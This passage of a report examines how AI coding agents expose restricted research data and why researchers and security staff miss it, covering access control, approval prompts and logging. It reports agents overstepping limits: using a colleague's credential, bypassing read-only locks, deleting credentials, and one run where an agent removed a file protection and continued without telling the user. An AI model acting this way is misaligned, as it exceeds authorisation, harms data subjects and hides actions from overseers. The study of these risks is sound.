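### Finding a locked file or somebody else's key

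Lim and Neo used a more realistic set-up. They cut off 100 recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents partway through, then used a model to simulate the user and the computer. Three newer models took over as the agent: Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

In one situation, the agent's own credential fails and a colleague's working credential is in a nearby file. The models used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of 100 runs. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro reasoned that "switching accounts might be risky", but switched anyway and submitted code under the colleague's name. When the simulated user objected, it used the colleague's account again to withdraw the submission.

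Those low rates partly reflect a lack of opportunity, because in some runs the agent never saw the credential. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave small models limited database accounts and planted an administrator's credential in a table. The agents used it in 24 of 4,032 trials (0.6%). But Qwen3.5-9B used it in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it (29%), and Gemma-4-12B in 4 of 34 (12%). The researchers calculated these higher rates after seeing their first results, so this analysis is exploratory. The higher rates are probably more relevant to a researcher with old keys scattered through a home directory.

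Kaya and colleagues also designed one task to test for this behaviour. The agents never found the planted credential in its 288 trials. In 127 of those trials, they guessed at administrator accounts instead, and the database rejected every attempt.

The models Lim and Neo tested overreached far more often with locked files than with credentials. When they had to edit a read-only file, they got around the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 runs. An agent could reasonably take a read-only setting for a fault, so the researchers repeated the test with a written project rule against editing such files or changing their permissions. With the rule in place, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never bypassed the lock, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 runs.

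In one run without the rule, GPT-5.6 Terra correctly identified a marker that prevents any change to a file. It removed the marker, edited the file and continued for another 60 messages without telling the user. It described each step as a routine repair, so someone skimming the log might not have noticed that the agent had removed a protection.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Overeager Coding Agents* that the wording of the user's request also matters. They count an action as overeager if the user did not authorise it, even implicitly, and it either changes something or reads a sensitive location, such as a folder of login keys. In one of their 500 scenarios, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains rubbish and the only copy of a live system's credentials. Three of the four agent products they tested deleted the credentials.

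In a set of paired scenarios, Claude Code overreached in 17.1% of cases when the request didn't spell out what the agent was allowed to do, and in none when the request did. Stating permissions helps least with unforeseen access, because a researcher can't tell an agent not to use a token they have forgotten. A general rule against using credentials that the user did not supply would cover more of these cases.

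The product around the model made an even larger difference. OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing, had rates of 0.2% to 4.5%. Rates in the other three products, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, ranged from 5.4% to 27.7%. The model Sonnet 4.6 alone ranged from 1.1% in one product to 27.7% in another. *SNARE* (2026), a related benchmark, found overeager behaviour in 19.5% of harmless tasks. Its scenarios were built to provoke such behaviour, so everyday rates are probably lower.

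Newer models do not always overreach less. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. It also gave GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra (released in September 2026), difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its public version, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The difference was smaller in a broader simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, for which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour with GPT-6 Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol. A researcher who switches to a newer model may therefore see less overreach, but still has reason to limit the model's access.

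### When a person acts on the agent's output: Meta

An agent can also expose data that it never opens. In March 2026 The Information used internal messages and an incident report to describe an incident at Meta. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent then posted an answer there without the engineer's approval.

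The employee who asked the question followed the advice. For almost two hours, unauthorised engineers could see internal data about the company and its users, according to Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026). Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", the second-highest level on its scale, though other security issues reportedly contributed to that rating. A spokesperson said that no user data was mishandled, and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that Meta found no evidence that anyone exploited the access.

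Meta also replied that a human could have given bad advice. That is a fair point about the advice, and the company's systems did allow one employee's mistake to expose a large amount of data. But Meta's reply doesn't explain why the agent posted the advice. The engineer had asked for an analysis and might have checked it or kept it private if the agent had not published it first.

ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* quotes Nik Kairinos, head of the AI safety company RAIDS AI, who says the agent needed no privileged access, only a human who trusted its output. This is mostly right, but the agent did need permission to post. If it had only been able to read the forum, the engineer would have had to decide whether to pass the answer on, and might still have done so with the same outcome. Limiting an agent's access to data would not have prevented this exposure, because the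 change that caused it used the second employee's permissions.

### Where data goes once an agent has read it

Once an agent has opened a file, the contents can end up in the agent's output, in logs and stored memory, and in documents that the agent shares with colleagues. They can also reach the company that runs the model and outside services.

Most leading models run on their provider's computers, so whatever the agent reads is sent there as part of the model's input. The provider may also process it for other purposes. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic's servers scan file contents and command results for hostile instructions. Whenever outside customers use GPT-6 Astra with tools, OpenAI monitors that use for signs of misaligned behaviour. These checks protect users, but they also mean more than one system handles the data.

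Some session data is also reviewed later. To compare auto mode with manual approval, Anthropic had a model regrade sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. It used only sessions from accounts whose owners had agreed to let their data be used for training and analysis. A researcher who accepted that setting for personal projects may not think of it when opening a restricted dataset from the same account.

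An agent can breach a data agreement just by reading a file. Suppose an agreement lets named members of a research team analyse hospital records for one study on the university's own servers. A researcher asks an agent to fix a script, and the agent opens a file of records to see how the columns are arranged. Although the agent publishes nothing, some of the records have gone to a company that the agreement does not name, on computers outside the university. Whether this counts as a breach depends on the wording of the agreement and on any contract between the university and that company.

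Running a model on the university's own servers keeps the records away from an outside provider, but the agent may still open records from a second study. If it does, it has used people's data for a purpose nobody approved, even though the data never left the university. The small models that are easiest to run locally also had the highest rates of over-privileged tool use in Yang and colleagues' test.

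Agent software commonly keeps a log of each session, which can include the commands the agent ran and their output. These logs can become public. Lim and Neo drew their sessions from a public collection of 5,851, which was gathered from 205 public code repositories and includes the conversations and the agents' tool calls. Even if a log is never shared, keeping it on a researcher's laptop may be a problem if the data rules forbid copies on personal devices, as CANDOR's do.

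Programs also print information while they run to help developers find faults, and agent software passes this output to the model. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and Liu (2026) attribute 73.5% of the credential-leaking flaws they found in agent skills to such debugging output. They looked only at credentials, but a script that prints the first few rows of a table of patient records would send those rows to the model in the same way.

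Some agents store facts from one session for use in later ones, and several people may share this memory. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a memory that held 763 past logins from many users. When an agent working for one user needed an app, the memory supplied another user's credential for 84.7% of the apps required, but the agents rarely used these credentials. In a harder test, the memory held no credential for the current user and presented someone else's as the user's own. Seven agents then used it in 80% to 94% of runs and changed the other person's account in up to 43% of runs.

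In that harder test, the agents made an honest mistake, since they had good reason to think the credential was the right one. Labelling each stored credential with its owner's name reduced misuse from 92 of 305 matched runs to 1, although agents then completed slightly fewer tasks when the memory contained no errors.

An agent's reports, charts, code and messages may reach people who aren't approved to see the underlying data. The risk is greater if the agent has read more than the researcher knows. A researcher who asked for averages from one dataset will probably check those averages, but may not recognise a figure that the agent took from another. Data can also leak through an intermediate step that nobody thinks of as an output, as happened when the engineer's token ended up on Anthropic's shared cluster.

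Data can go to **outside services** such as email, public websites and online tools. In another case from Anthropic's log, an agent prepared to share a script for debugging by posting it on GitHub Gist, a site for short pieces of code. Under Anthropic's check, this counts as a data leak because the user may consider the script confidential.

An automated check can stop an agent from posting a file or sending an email, because each requires an action beyond reading the data. Reading alone sends the data to the provider and the session log, so the researcher can keep it out of both only by preventing the agent from opening the file.

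### What can be undone

Lost data can often be recovered, but backups don't help once the wrong people have seen the data. When Kaya and colleagues ran a fixed set of damaging commands on four common database systems, the vendors' minimum recommended backups restored every protected record. PocketOS also recovered its database.

Logs and stored memory are the easiest of the four to clean up if they are on the organisation's own systems and staff can find every copy. Finding every copy can be difficult. Chen and colleagues found that credentials remained in copies of a skill after its developer had removed them from the original. The access system proposed by Parkinson and colleagues relies on the agent's context, memory and caches disappearing at the end of each session, and they acknowledge that it cannot track data that has passed to an unrelated person or program.

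An organisation can withdraw a shared report or close off access, as happened at Meta within about two hours. It knows which colleagues saw the data and can ask them to delete their copies, though they may remember what they read. It can also ask a model provider to delete the data, but it usually cannot check that every copy is gone. If the provider has already trained a model on the data, deleting the stored session does not remove the data's influence on that model.

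Publication on an outside site is the hardest to reverse, because strangers may have copied the data before anyone takes it down. The organisation can cancel a leaked credential, which makes every copy useless, though it still has to check what anyone did with the credential before then. It has no way to make copies of a study participant's medical records useless.

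## Why the researcher does not foresee the exposure

Researchers have to foresee an exposure to prevent it, but they think about their work as tasks, such as calculating averages or fixing a script. Computers grant access to files, accounts and commands, so the researcher has to work out which of these a task requires, and usually has no way to check the result.

### Thinking in tasks, granting access in commands

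Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, give the example of a user who wants an agent to add one event to a calendar. In current systems, the user has to give the agent the whole calendar interface, which also lets it read and change every other event. They built a system with narrower permissions, such as creating events on one particular day. This lets users match the permissions to the task, but they still have to work out which ones it needs and grant them correctly.

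Approval prompts have the same problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not how it would affect the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks like a routine installation step, but a user who approves it authorises whatever code that file contains.

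Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. Participants understood their agents mainly through what they could review, such as outputs, changed files and logs, and were much less sure what data an agent used or what it did in the background. They were also wary of letting agents touch sensitive data, but this caution protects a dataset only if the user can tell from the prompt that the command will open it.

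A researcher who wanted to check all of an agent's access in advance would have to visit several screens. File permissions are in the operating system, token scopes on the website that issued the token, connectors in the agent's settings, allow-rules in a configuration file and roles in the cloud provider's console. Each screen may be accurate, but none lists what the agent can reach by combining these permissions, and none shows a forgotten key in an old folder.

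### Misjudging file permissions before agents existed

People made this kind of mistake long before AI agents, even when a single computer held all the access rules. CERIAS's *Expandable Grids*, a page from Purdue University's information security centre, describes a Windows XP user called wesley. He can change a certain file because he belongs to a group with permission to do so, but his own permissions screen makes it look as if he can only read it. The group's rules are on a different screen. User studies found that many people misread this case.

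Reeder and Maxion (2005), in *User interface dependability through goal-error prevention*, asked 24 people to set file permissions using either the Windows XP screen or Salmon, an alternative that presented the necessary information better. On one representative task, Salmon users were up to four times as accurate. They also made 94% fewer goal errors, which are mistakes about what needs doing rather than slips in doing it. So the Windows users mainly had trouble working out what to change.

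In a larger experiment, Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2008), in *Expandable grids for visualizing and authoring computer security policies*, compared the Windows screen with a grid that displays the combined effect of all the rules. Each square of the grid shows whether one user can open one file. There were 36 participants, whom Endert (2009), in *Visualization*, a lecture on the study, describes as engineering undergraduates without experience of administering computers. Bauer (2009), in *Why Usability Can't Be Just Skin Deep*, gives the share of participants who completed each type of task correctly, with a small and a large set of files:

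| Task | Windows, small set | Grid, small set | Windows, large set | Grid, large set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a simple change | 94% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Read simple permissions | 56% | 89% | 56% | 61% |
| Read complex permissions | 17% | 94% | 39% | 100% |
| Resolve a complex conflict between rules | 0% | 89% | 6% | 100% |

Windows users had no trouble changing a setting but failed when they had to work out the combined effect of several rules. A researcher has to do the same kind of working out to know an agent's effective access.

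Part of the grid's advantage came from a second change the experimenters had made, to how the computer settled conflicts between rules. Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2009) separated the two effects in *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability*. They divided 54 students in technical subjects into three groups of 18 and asked them to manage the files of an imaginary music department. Over six tasks with conflicting rules, accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary Windows, 41.7% with the grid and Windows' own method of settling conflicts, and 70.4% with the grid and a simpler method.

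One of these tasks closely resembles the problem of unforeseen access. Lance, a teaching assistant, had left for another job. Participants had to remove him from this year's group of head assistants and make sure that he couldn't open anything in an administrative folder. A rule already denied him access to the folder, but he still belonged to last year's group, which had permission to read the gradebook inside it. Windows gave the file's rule priority over the folder's, so Lance could still read the grades.

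None of the 18 people using ordinary Windows completed this task correctly. About ten minutes of training had just shown them how to check effective permissions, which they could reach in three clicks, and warned them that these can differ from the rules on screen. With the grid, which displayed Lance's remaining access in plain view, 39% succeeded. With both the grid and the simpler method, 94% succeeded, mainly because the computer then denied Lance the gradebook without further action.

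These were students using an old version of Windows, and professional administrators would probably have done better. But an approved researcher often isn't a professional administrator either. An agent's access is also harder to work out than Lance's, because it depends on several systems and no effective-permissions page covers them all.

### Approving a dangerous command

If researchers can't foresee what an agent can reach, they might still stop it when it asks for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that 15 of 21 production systems use some form of approval while the agent is running. Many organisations therefore depend on users to refuse bad requests.

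Anthropic tested how well people review approval prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

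Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command they were asked to approve. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts.

Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not say how it chose when to show the command to each tester. People who click through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which could explain part of the fall. Fatigue is still a likely cause, since earlier research on security warnings, which Salerno and colleagues review, also found that people pay less attention after repeated exposure.

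The testers were not working on their own projects. People whose own data is at stake may read more carefully, so a researcher might refuse more often than 13.6% of the time. People who know they are being evaluated also tend to take more care, though, which would make a researcher's refusal rate lower. The unfamiliar setting makes the exact rate doubtful, but it doesn't explain why refusals were rarer late in a session, because the early and late testers all worked in that setting.

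Anthropic also found that users working on real projects approve 97% of prompts. Most requests are harmless, so even an attentive user would approve nearly all of them, and the rate doesn't prove carelessness. The experiment is stronger evidence because every approval in it was a mistake. There is also some evidence of such mistakes in real work. Of the sessions with manual approval that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. Flagged sessions are not typical, so this figure is weak evidence of how often such actions occur overall.

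Anthropic's case for its automated check is stronger if people perform poorly, so the company had an interest in which commands the study used and which results it released. That is a good reason to be cautious about the size of the gap between people and the check. It is a weaker reason to doubt that most testers approved something they should have refused, because more favourable commands would have had to change hundreds of answers to overturn that finding.

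Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Reviewing the code would not reveal that the agent had read a confidential file while writing it, because reading a file leaves no trace in the finished program.

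Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. A survey can't show whether this knowledge makes people careless, because heavy users probably hear about more incidents and also face more prompts. Still, the result suggests that telling researchers about past incidents may not be enough to make them read prompts.

### Judging plans and judging commands

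Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they are evidently willing to disagree with an agent.

A plan describes the work in the user's terms. If an agent proposes to remove duplicate patients before calculating averages, a medical researcher knows whether that is right for the study. But if it asks to run a long shell command, the researcher has to know what the command does, which files it will open and what those files contain. People can probably judge an agent's work best when it is described as a task, which is also how they gave the instruction.

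The two rates might differ for other reasons. Plans come up less often, so users have less chance to tire of them. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another method, and asking for a new version takes little effort. The 39% rejection rate shows that people engage with plans, but many of those rejections may have nothing to do with safety.

Even someone who reads an agent's plan carefully could fail to foresee what the agent will access. A plan to calculate averages from one dataset may be sensible and still leave out which credentials the agent will use if the first one fails. At PocketOS, the agent looked for a token only after it ran into a problem, so the original plan could hardly have mentioned the token. Reviewing plans would help more if each plan had to name the files, accounts and outside services involved, and if the agent needed approval before using any others.

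Users can also watch the agent and step in. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites usage data suggesting that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. This is a sensible way to supervise a long task that is slowly going wrong, but it is less useful against disclosure, which may be complete before anyone reads the log entry.

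### Writing the rules in advance

Another option is to let people set permissions once, calmly, before the work starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through one day of errands, emails and an airport trip. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a trip budget.

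The participants worked under one of three arrangements:

- 34 people approved or refused every action themselves.
- 44 people had a model that let some actions through and passed the rest to them. It passed on all seven overreach actions.
- 35 people first wrote a policy, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

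All three groups saw the same plain-language descriptions of what the assistant wanted to do. The people who wrote policies blocked about 40% of the overreach, compared with 59.6% for those who approved each action and 53.9% for those with the model. After adjustment, the policy group was 20.1 percentage points behind the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was 14.5 points behind the model group, but this gap was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed nearly all the necessary actions.

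The policies failed mostly because they left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule, and participants approved the other 133 by hand when the assistant asked.

Private information is the category closest to a researcher's restricted data. Both private-data actions in the simulation were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without preventing any necessary work. Ten people chose "never", 23 chose "ask" and two chose "allow". Of the 23 who chose "ask", 17 agreed when the assistant asked to read private messages and 15 agreed when it asked to read their bank transactions.

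It is not clear why the policy group approved so much. Part of the difference in approval rates arises because people who had chosen "never" no longer saw the prompts. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the assistant read private messages for 19 of all 35 people in the policy group (54%), including those who had chosen "never" or "allow", compared with 12 of the 34 people (35%) in the group that approved each action. Perhaps writing a policy made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan's data can't confirm this, though participants in all three groups reported a similarly high sense of control.

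The simulation lasted about 11 minutes and put nobody's real money or messages at risk. The four categories were also broad, so a participant who wanted the assistant to delete one thing but not another had good reason to choose "ask". Yan recruited some of the policy group after the random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them. An approved researcher who knows the data rules might write firmer policies than these participants did. The point that applies best to research is that choosing "ask" postpones a decision until the researcher is in the middle of other work. The researcher could instead decide in advance by writing a rule that the agent must never open a second study's dataset, but would have to think of it first.

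### Who pays for narrow access

Even a researcher who sees the risk clearly may not think limiting the agent's access is worth the trouble. Creating a narrow token, moving files and answering prompts all take time, and the researcher may have to repeat this work for the next task. Writing rules in advance may not save much time. In Yan's experiment, it cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but once the time spent writing the rules was included, the total time saved was too small to be statistically reliable.

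If an exposure happens at all, it comes later, and much of the harm falls on other people. Suppose, with invented figures, that limiting access takes ten minutes per task and a researcher gives an agent 200 tasks a year, which adds up to about 33 hours. Suppose also that broad access carries a 1% yearly chance of an exposure, which would take up 100 hours of the researcher's time and 10,000 hours of other people's time in investigating the leak, informing study participants and dealing with the consequences. The researcher's own expected loss is 1% of 100 hours, or one hour. The expected loss to everyone is 1% of 10,100 hours, or 101 hours. Limiting access is well worth the time overall, but the researcher would spend 33 hours to save an expected one hour of their own.

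An institution can give researchers a stronger reason to prevent exposure by penalising it, for example by withdrawing their access to the data, which might end a project. But a penalty has little effect on researchers who don't know they have given the agent access, and it may discourage them from reporting a mistake.

Employers can unintentionally discourage people from scrutinising agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that productivity targets, such as maximising the volume of output, have this effect, and recommends that organisations reward good oversight instead. Anthropic advertises that Team and Enterprise customers who use its automatic mode submit about 25% more code changes. This may be because heavier users are more likely to turn it on, but the figure still gives managers a reason to want fewer interruptions. Engineers at Gusto, a payroll software company,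 had been moving towards switching off permission checks entirely because they were tired of the prompts.

Poor tools add to the effort of setting permissions. Reeder and colleagues noted in their 2009 study that people who get frustrated because they can't set the permissions they want may settle for looser ones than necessary. Many agent users seem to have done so. In 80 of the 290 incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the user had let actions run without approval. Approving each action could mean answering hundreds of prompts in one session.

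Developers want limits on their agents. Wu and colleagues asked surveyed developers what would make them grant agents more autonomy. In more than half of the answers, developers asked for agents whose actions are bounded, observable or reversible. But granting broad access saves time immediately, and usually nothing bad happens. After months without an incident, the arrangement can seem safe, even if the agent has been reading files it should never have opened. The people whose records are in those files had no say in the agent's access settings and may never learn what they were.

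## Why security staff do not foresee it either

Security staff have controls that do not depend on the researcher's judgement. They vet people before giving them access, review permissions, keep logs and watch for suspicious behaviour. But organisations designed these controls for people who do their own work, so each control misses some risks when a researcher hands the work to an agent.

### Vetting the researcher but not the agent

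Organisations vet researchers to check whether they can be trusted with certain data and know the rules. An approved researcher can then pass the data to software that nobody has assessed. Even if security staff have approved one agent, the researcher may later switch to another model, install a skill or add a connector. These changes do not prompt a new check because the researcher's job and study stay the same.

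Security staff may not know that the agent exists. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 445 IT and security professionals in autumn 2025. Its *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that 54% of organisations had between 1 and 100 agents that nobody had approved. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

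It may also be unclear who should assess an agent. Another of the association's surveys covered more than 200 organisations and was sponsored by Aembit, which sells tools for managing agents' access. Hillary Baron (2026) reports in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* that security teams had the main responsibility for agents' identity and access in 28% of organisations, engineering teams in 21% and IT departments in 19%. Specialist identity and access teams led in only 9%, and another 9% had no clear owner. At a university, a data committee might approve the researcher while the computing department approves the agent, without either considering what the two can do together.

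### Reviewing permissions but not effective access

In an access review, a manager or data owner checks a list of accounts and permissions to confirm that people still need them. If a researcher has approval for three datasets, the list shows those three and the reviewer approves it. The list does not show that an agent uses the account, or that an old folder contains a key to a fourth dataset. A review would probably have missed the problem with PocketOS's token too, because the company didn't know what the token could do.

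Reviews happen at intervals, but an agent's permissions can change during a session. *When Answering Is Administering* (2026) compares coding agents with older role-based access systems, which separate the right to use a role from the right to assign it and limit who can assign it. In a coding agent, anyone who can answer an approval prompt can also change the rules. A researcher who clicks "don't ask again" is therefore acting as an administrator, though nobody appointed them, and a reviewer may never see the settings file that records the change.

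Some systems limit this kind of self-service. Kubernetes, which manages programs running across many computers, lets a user create a role only with permissions that the user already holds. This stops people from giving themselves more access, but it does little to limit an agent that starts with all of its user's permissions.

### What no access review can prove

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no tool can calculate in advance, for every permission system, everything an agent could come to reach.

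They modelled permissions as a table called an access matrix. Each row is a user or program, each column is a resource, and each cell lists what that user or program may do with that resource. A fixed set of commands can change the table. A command first checks whether certain rights are present. If they are, it makes one or more elementary changes, such as adding a right, deleting a right or creating a new resource. In one example, Sam creates a file called Data, which makes him its owner, and then gives Joe the right to read it.

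The "safety" question is whether some sequence of commands, run from a given starting table, could add a particular right to a cell that lacked it. Harrison and colleagues proved that this is undecidable in general, so no procedure can answer it correctly in every case.

Their proof shows that a permission table can imitate any Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. A chain of users, each owning the next, stands for the tape. Each user's rights over itself stand for the symbol at that point, and one extra right marks the machine's position and current state. Each command carries out one move of the machine, creating another user when the machine needs more tape. A particular right appears in the table exactly when the machine reaches its final state. Mathematicians already knew that no procedure can predict this for every machine, so no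 procedure can answer the safety question for every permission system.

This result does not apply to more restricted systems. If every command makes only one elementary change, a procedure can always answer the question. Tripunitara and Li later corrected an error in the original analysis of this case, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, and the conclusion still held. But creating a file and becoming its owner takes two changes, and Harrison and colleagues themselves called systems limited to one change per command "not terribly realistic". *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (2025) still makes a similar assumption in its main result about a newer type of permission system.

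A procedure can also settle the question for any system that cannot create new users or resources, because its table has a limited number of possible states. But an account with 120 permissions, each either on or off, has 2^120 possible states, or about 10^36. Although the procedure need not try them all, Harrison and colleagues showed that the question is so hard that the time needed probably grows exponentially with the size of the table.

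The take-grant model is more practical. It has a few fixed rules that let users take rights from others, grant their own rights, create resources and remove rights. *The Design and Demonstration of an Actor-Based, Application-Aware Access Control Evaluation Framework* (2013) reports Lipton and Snyder's proof that the time needed to answer the safety question in a restricted system of this kind grows only in proportion to the system's size.

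For a university or company, the main obstacle is an incomplete table of access rights, rather than the 1976 result. Harrison and colleagues stressed that the result does not rule out proving a particular arrangement safe, and an organisation can choose rules simple enough to analyse. But the analysis needs a complete table, because if nobody has recorded that a key is in an old folder, even a perfect procedure will give the wrong answer about who can use it.

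Agents also undermine an assumption about trust. Harrison and colleagues noted that the safety question is useful only if the analyst leaves out "reliable" users, who could pass on a right but are trusted not to. Otherwise the answer is nearly always that the right could spread. An analyst would normally leave out a vetted researcher. Once an agent works under the researcher's account, the analyst has to include that account, and the answer may again be that almost anything could happen. That answer is correct, but it gives staff little idea of what the agent will actually do.

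The table also does not record the purpose of an action. According to *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026), access decisions still use the same basic unit as these early models: one user, one resource and one right. A researcher may have the right to read a dataset for one study, and the system will also allow an agent to read it when looking for an example of how to format dates.

### Logging the agent under the researcher's name

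An activity log typically records which account did what and when. If an agent using the researcher's account opens a table of patient records, the entry may look the same as if the researcher had opened it. Aembit notes that a system can often confirm that an action was authorised but not whether a person or an agent started it.

In Baron's survey, 31% of organisations said their agents operated under a human user's identity, and 43% said their agents used shared service accounts (accounts for software). Respondents could choose more than one answer. Only 32% could "very clearly" tell an agent's actions from a person's. The survey's summary says the other 68% "cannot clearly distinguish" them, which is slightly too strong because some of those respondents could presumably do so fairly well.

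The same survey found that 69% at least somewhat agreed that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or to whoever started it. Both findings can be true if staff can work out what happened by investigating but cannot see it at a glance. Even then, knowing that a researcher started the agent does not show whether the researcher asked it to open the patient records.

DTEX, an insider-threat company, tested an agent in a typical office set-up. CyberScoop's *Your AI agent could become your biggest insider threat* reported in June 2026 that an organisation that does not log and audit the prompts its staff give to agents may be unable to establish how a leak happened, or even whether the agent acted on its own initiative or followed hostile instructions. The organisation then cannot choose a sensible remedy, because retraining the researcher would not stop a prompt injection, and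 filtering hostile text would not stop an agent from overreaching.

More detailed logs may contain restricted data that the agent read. The organisation then has another copy to protect, and the security staff who read the log may lack approval to see that data.

Managers may overestimate how much they can see of what AI agents do. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. In it, 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. A manager could say yes to the first question knowing only that an agent connects to a research database, but an investigator would need to know which records it opened.

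### Watching for human motives and human speed

Security staff monitoring for insider threats commonly look for signs of a motive, such as a grievance or money trouble, and for behaviour that is unusual for that person. A well-meaning researcher has no such motive, and the agent's activity may not look unusual because the researcher reads sensitive files as part of the job. DTEX's Alex Desmond gives CyberScoop the example of a user who routinely downloads sensitive files to work on them locally. An agent on that computer then has access to all of them, and the downloads may be too ordinary to stand out.

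Speed is another common warning sign, because a person who opens hundreds of files in a few minutes may be about to steal them. An agent may open as many just to answer a simple question. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 researchers each run one agent session a day, that every session triggers the alert for rapid reading, and that one session in 1,000 opens something it should not. In five working days, staff would receive 1,000 alerts, of which one would matter. Raising the threshold would reduce the alerts, but an agent that opens a single wrong file would still go unnoticed.

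Agents can also do harm before a person has time to respond. Desmond says that defenders now have 10 to 30 minutes to react to a cyberattack, down from a couple of hours six months earlier. After an incident in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that organisations should no longer assume that a sophisticated operation needs continuous human direction, proceeds one step at a time, or is limited by human attention.

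### How confident security leaders are

*Agents Without Guardrails*, an August 2026 report by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), is based on a survey of 202 technology and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were using or considering agents. The sponsor, Cequence Security, sells protection for agents. According to Cequence's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, 94% of respondents were confident that their agents did not have more access than they needed, but only 33% gave agents least-privilege access. The rest relied on broad standing permissions, which they reviewed periodically, rarely or never.

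Since 94% of respondents were confident and 33% applied least privilege, at least 61% were confident without applying it. How surprising this is depends on what "confident" means. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (2026) describes the 94% as "at least somewhat confident", while SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* says they had "at least moderate confidence". Someone who is only somewhat confident may well suspect that a few agents have too much access.

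The survey also found that 65% of organisations had seen an agent act outside its intended scope. About 29% reported a measurable effect, such as exposed data or disrupted work, and 36% reported a near miss caught before it did any damage. Since these figures add up to 65%, more than half of the organisations that had seen an agent exceed its scope apparently suffered no measurable harm.

Many respondents would have struggled to catch such an action quickly. Only 34% checked an agent's authorisation at the moment it acted, and 32% could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes. Another 55% needed hours and manual work, which would be too late to stop an agent from sending a confidential file to an outside service. About 46% could not easily produce a complete record of an agent's actions over the previous 30 days, and 47% could not reliably list all their agents.

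The survey that Zenity financed found that agents had overstepped their permissions at 53% of organisations. Zenity's head, Ben Kliger, nevertheless called such violations "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", apparently because only 8% of respondents said that their agents never exceed their permissions. The remaining 39% may not have known.

The surveys are weak evidence of how often agents overstep. Both sponsors sell remedies for the problem, and the figures come from managers' reports rather than audits. Managers who lack good records may also miss cases, which would make the figures too low. The surveys are better evidence that managers are overconfident, because the respondents themselves reported both their confidence and their lack of controls.

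### Open internet access at the AI Security Institute

Two incidents in July 2026 show that experts can have these blind spots too. One was at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI gave the agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse to measure the models' full abilities.

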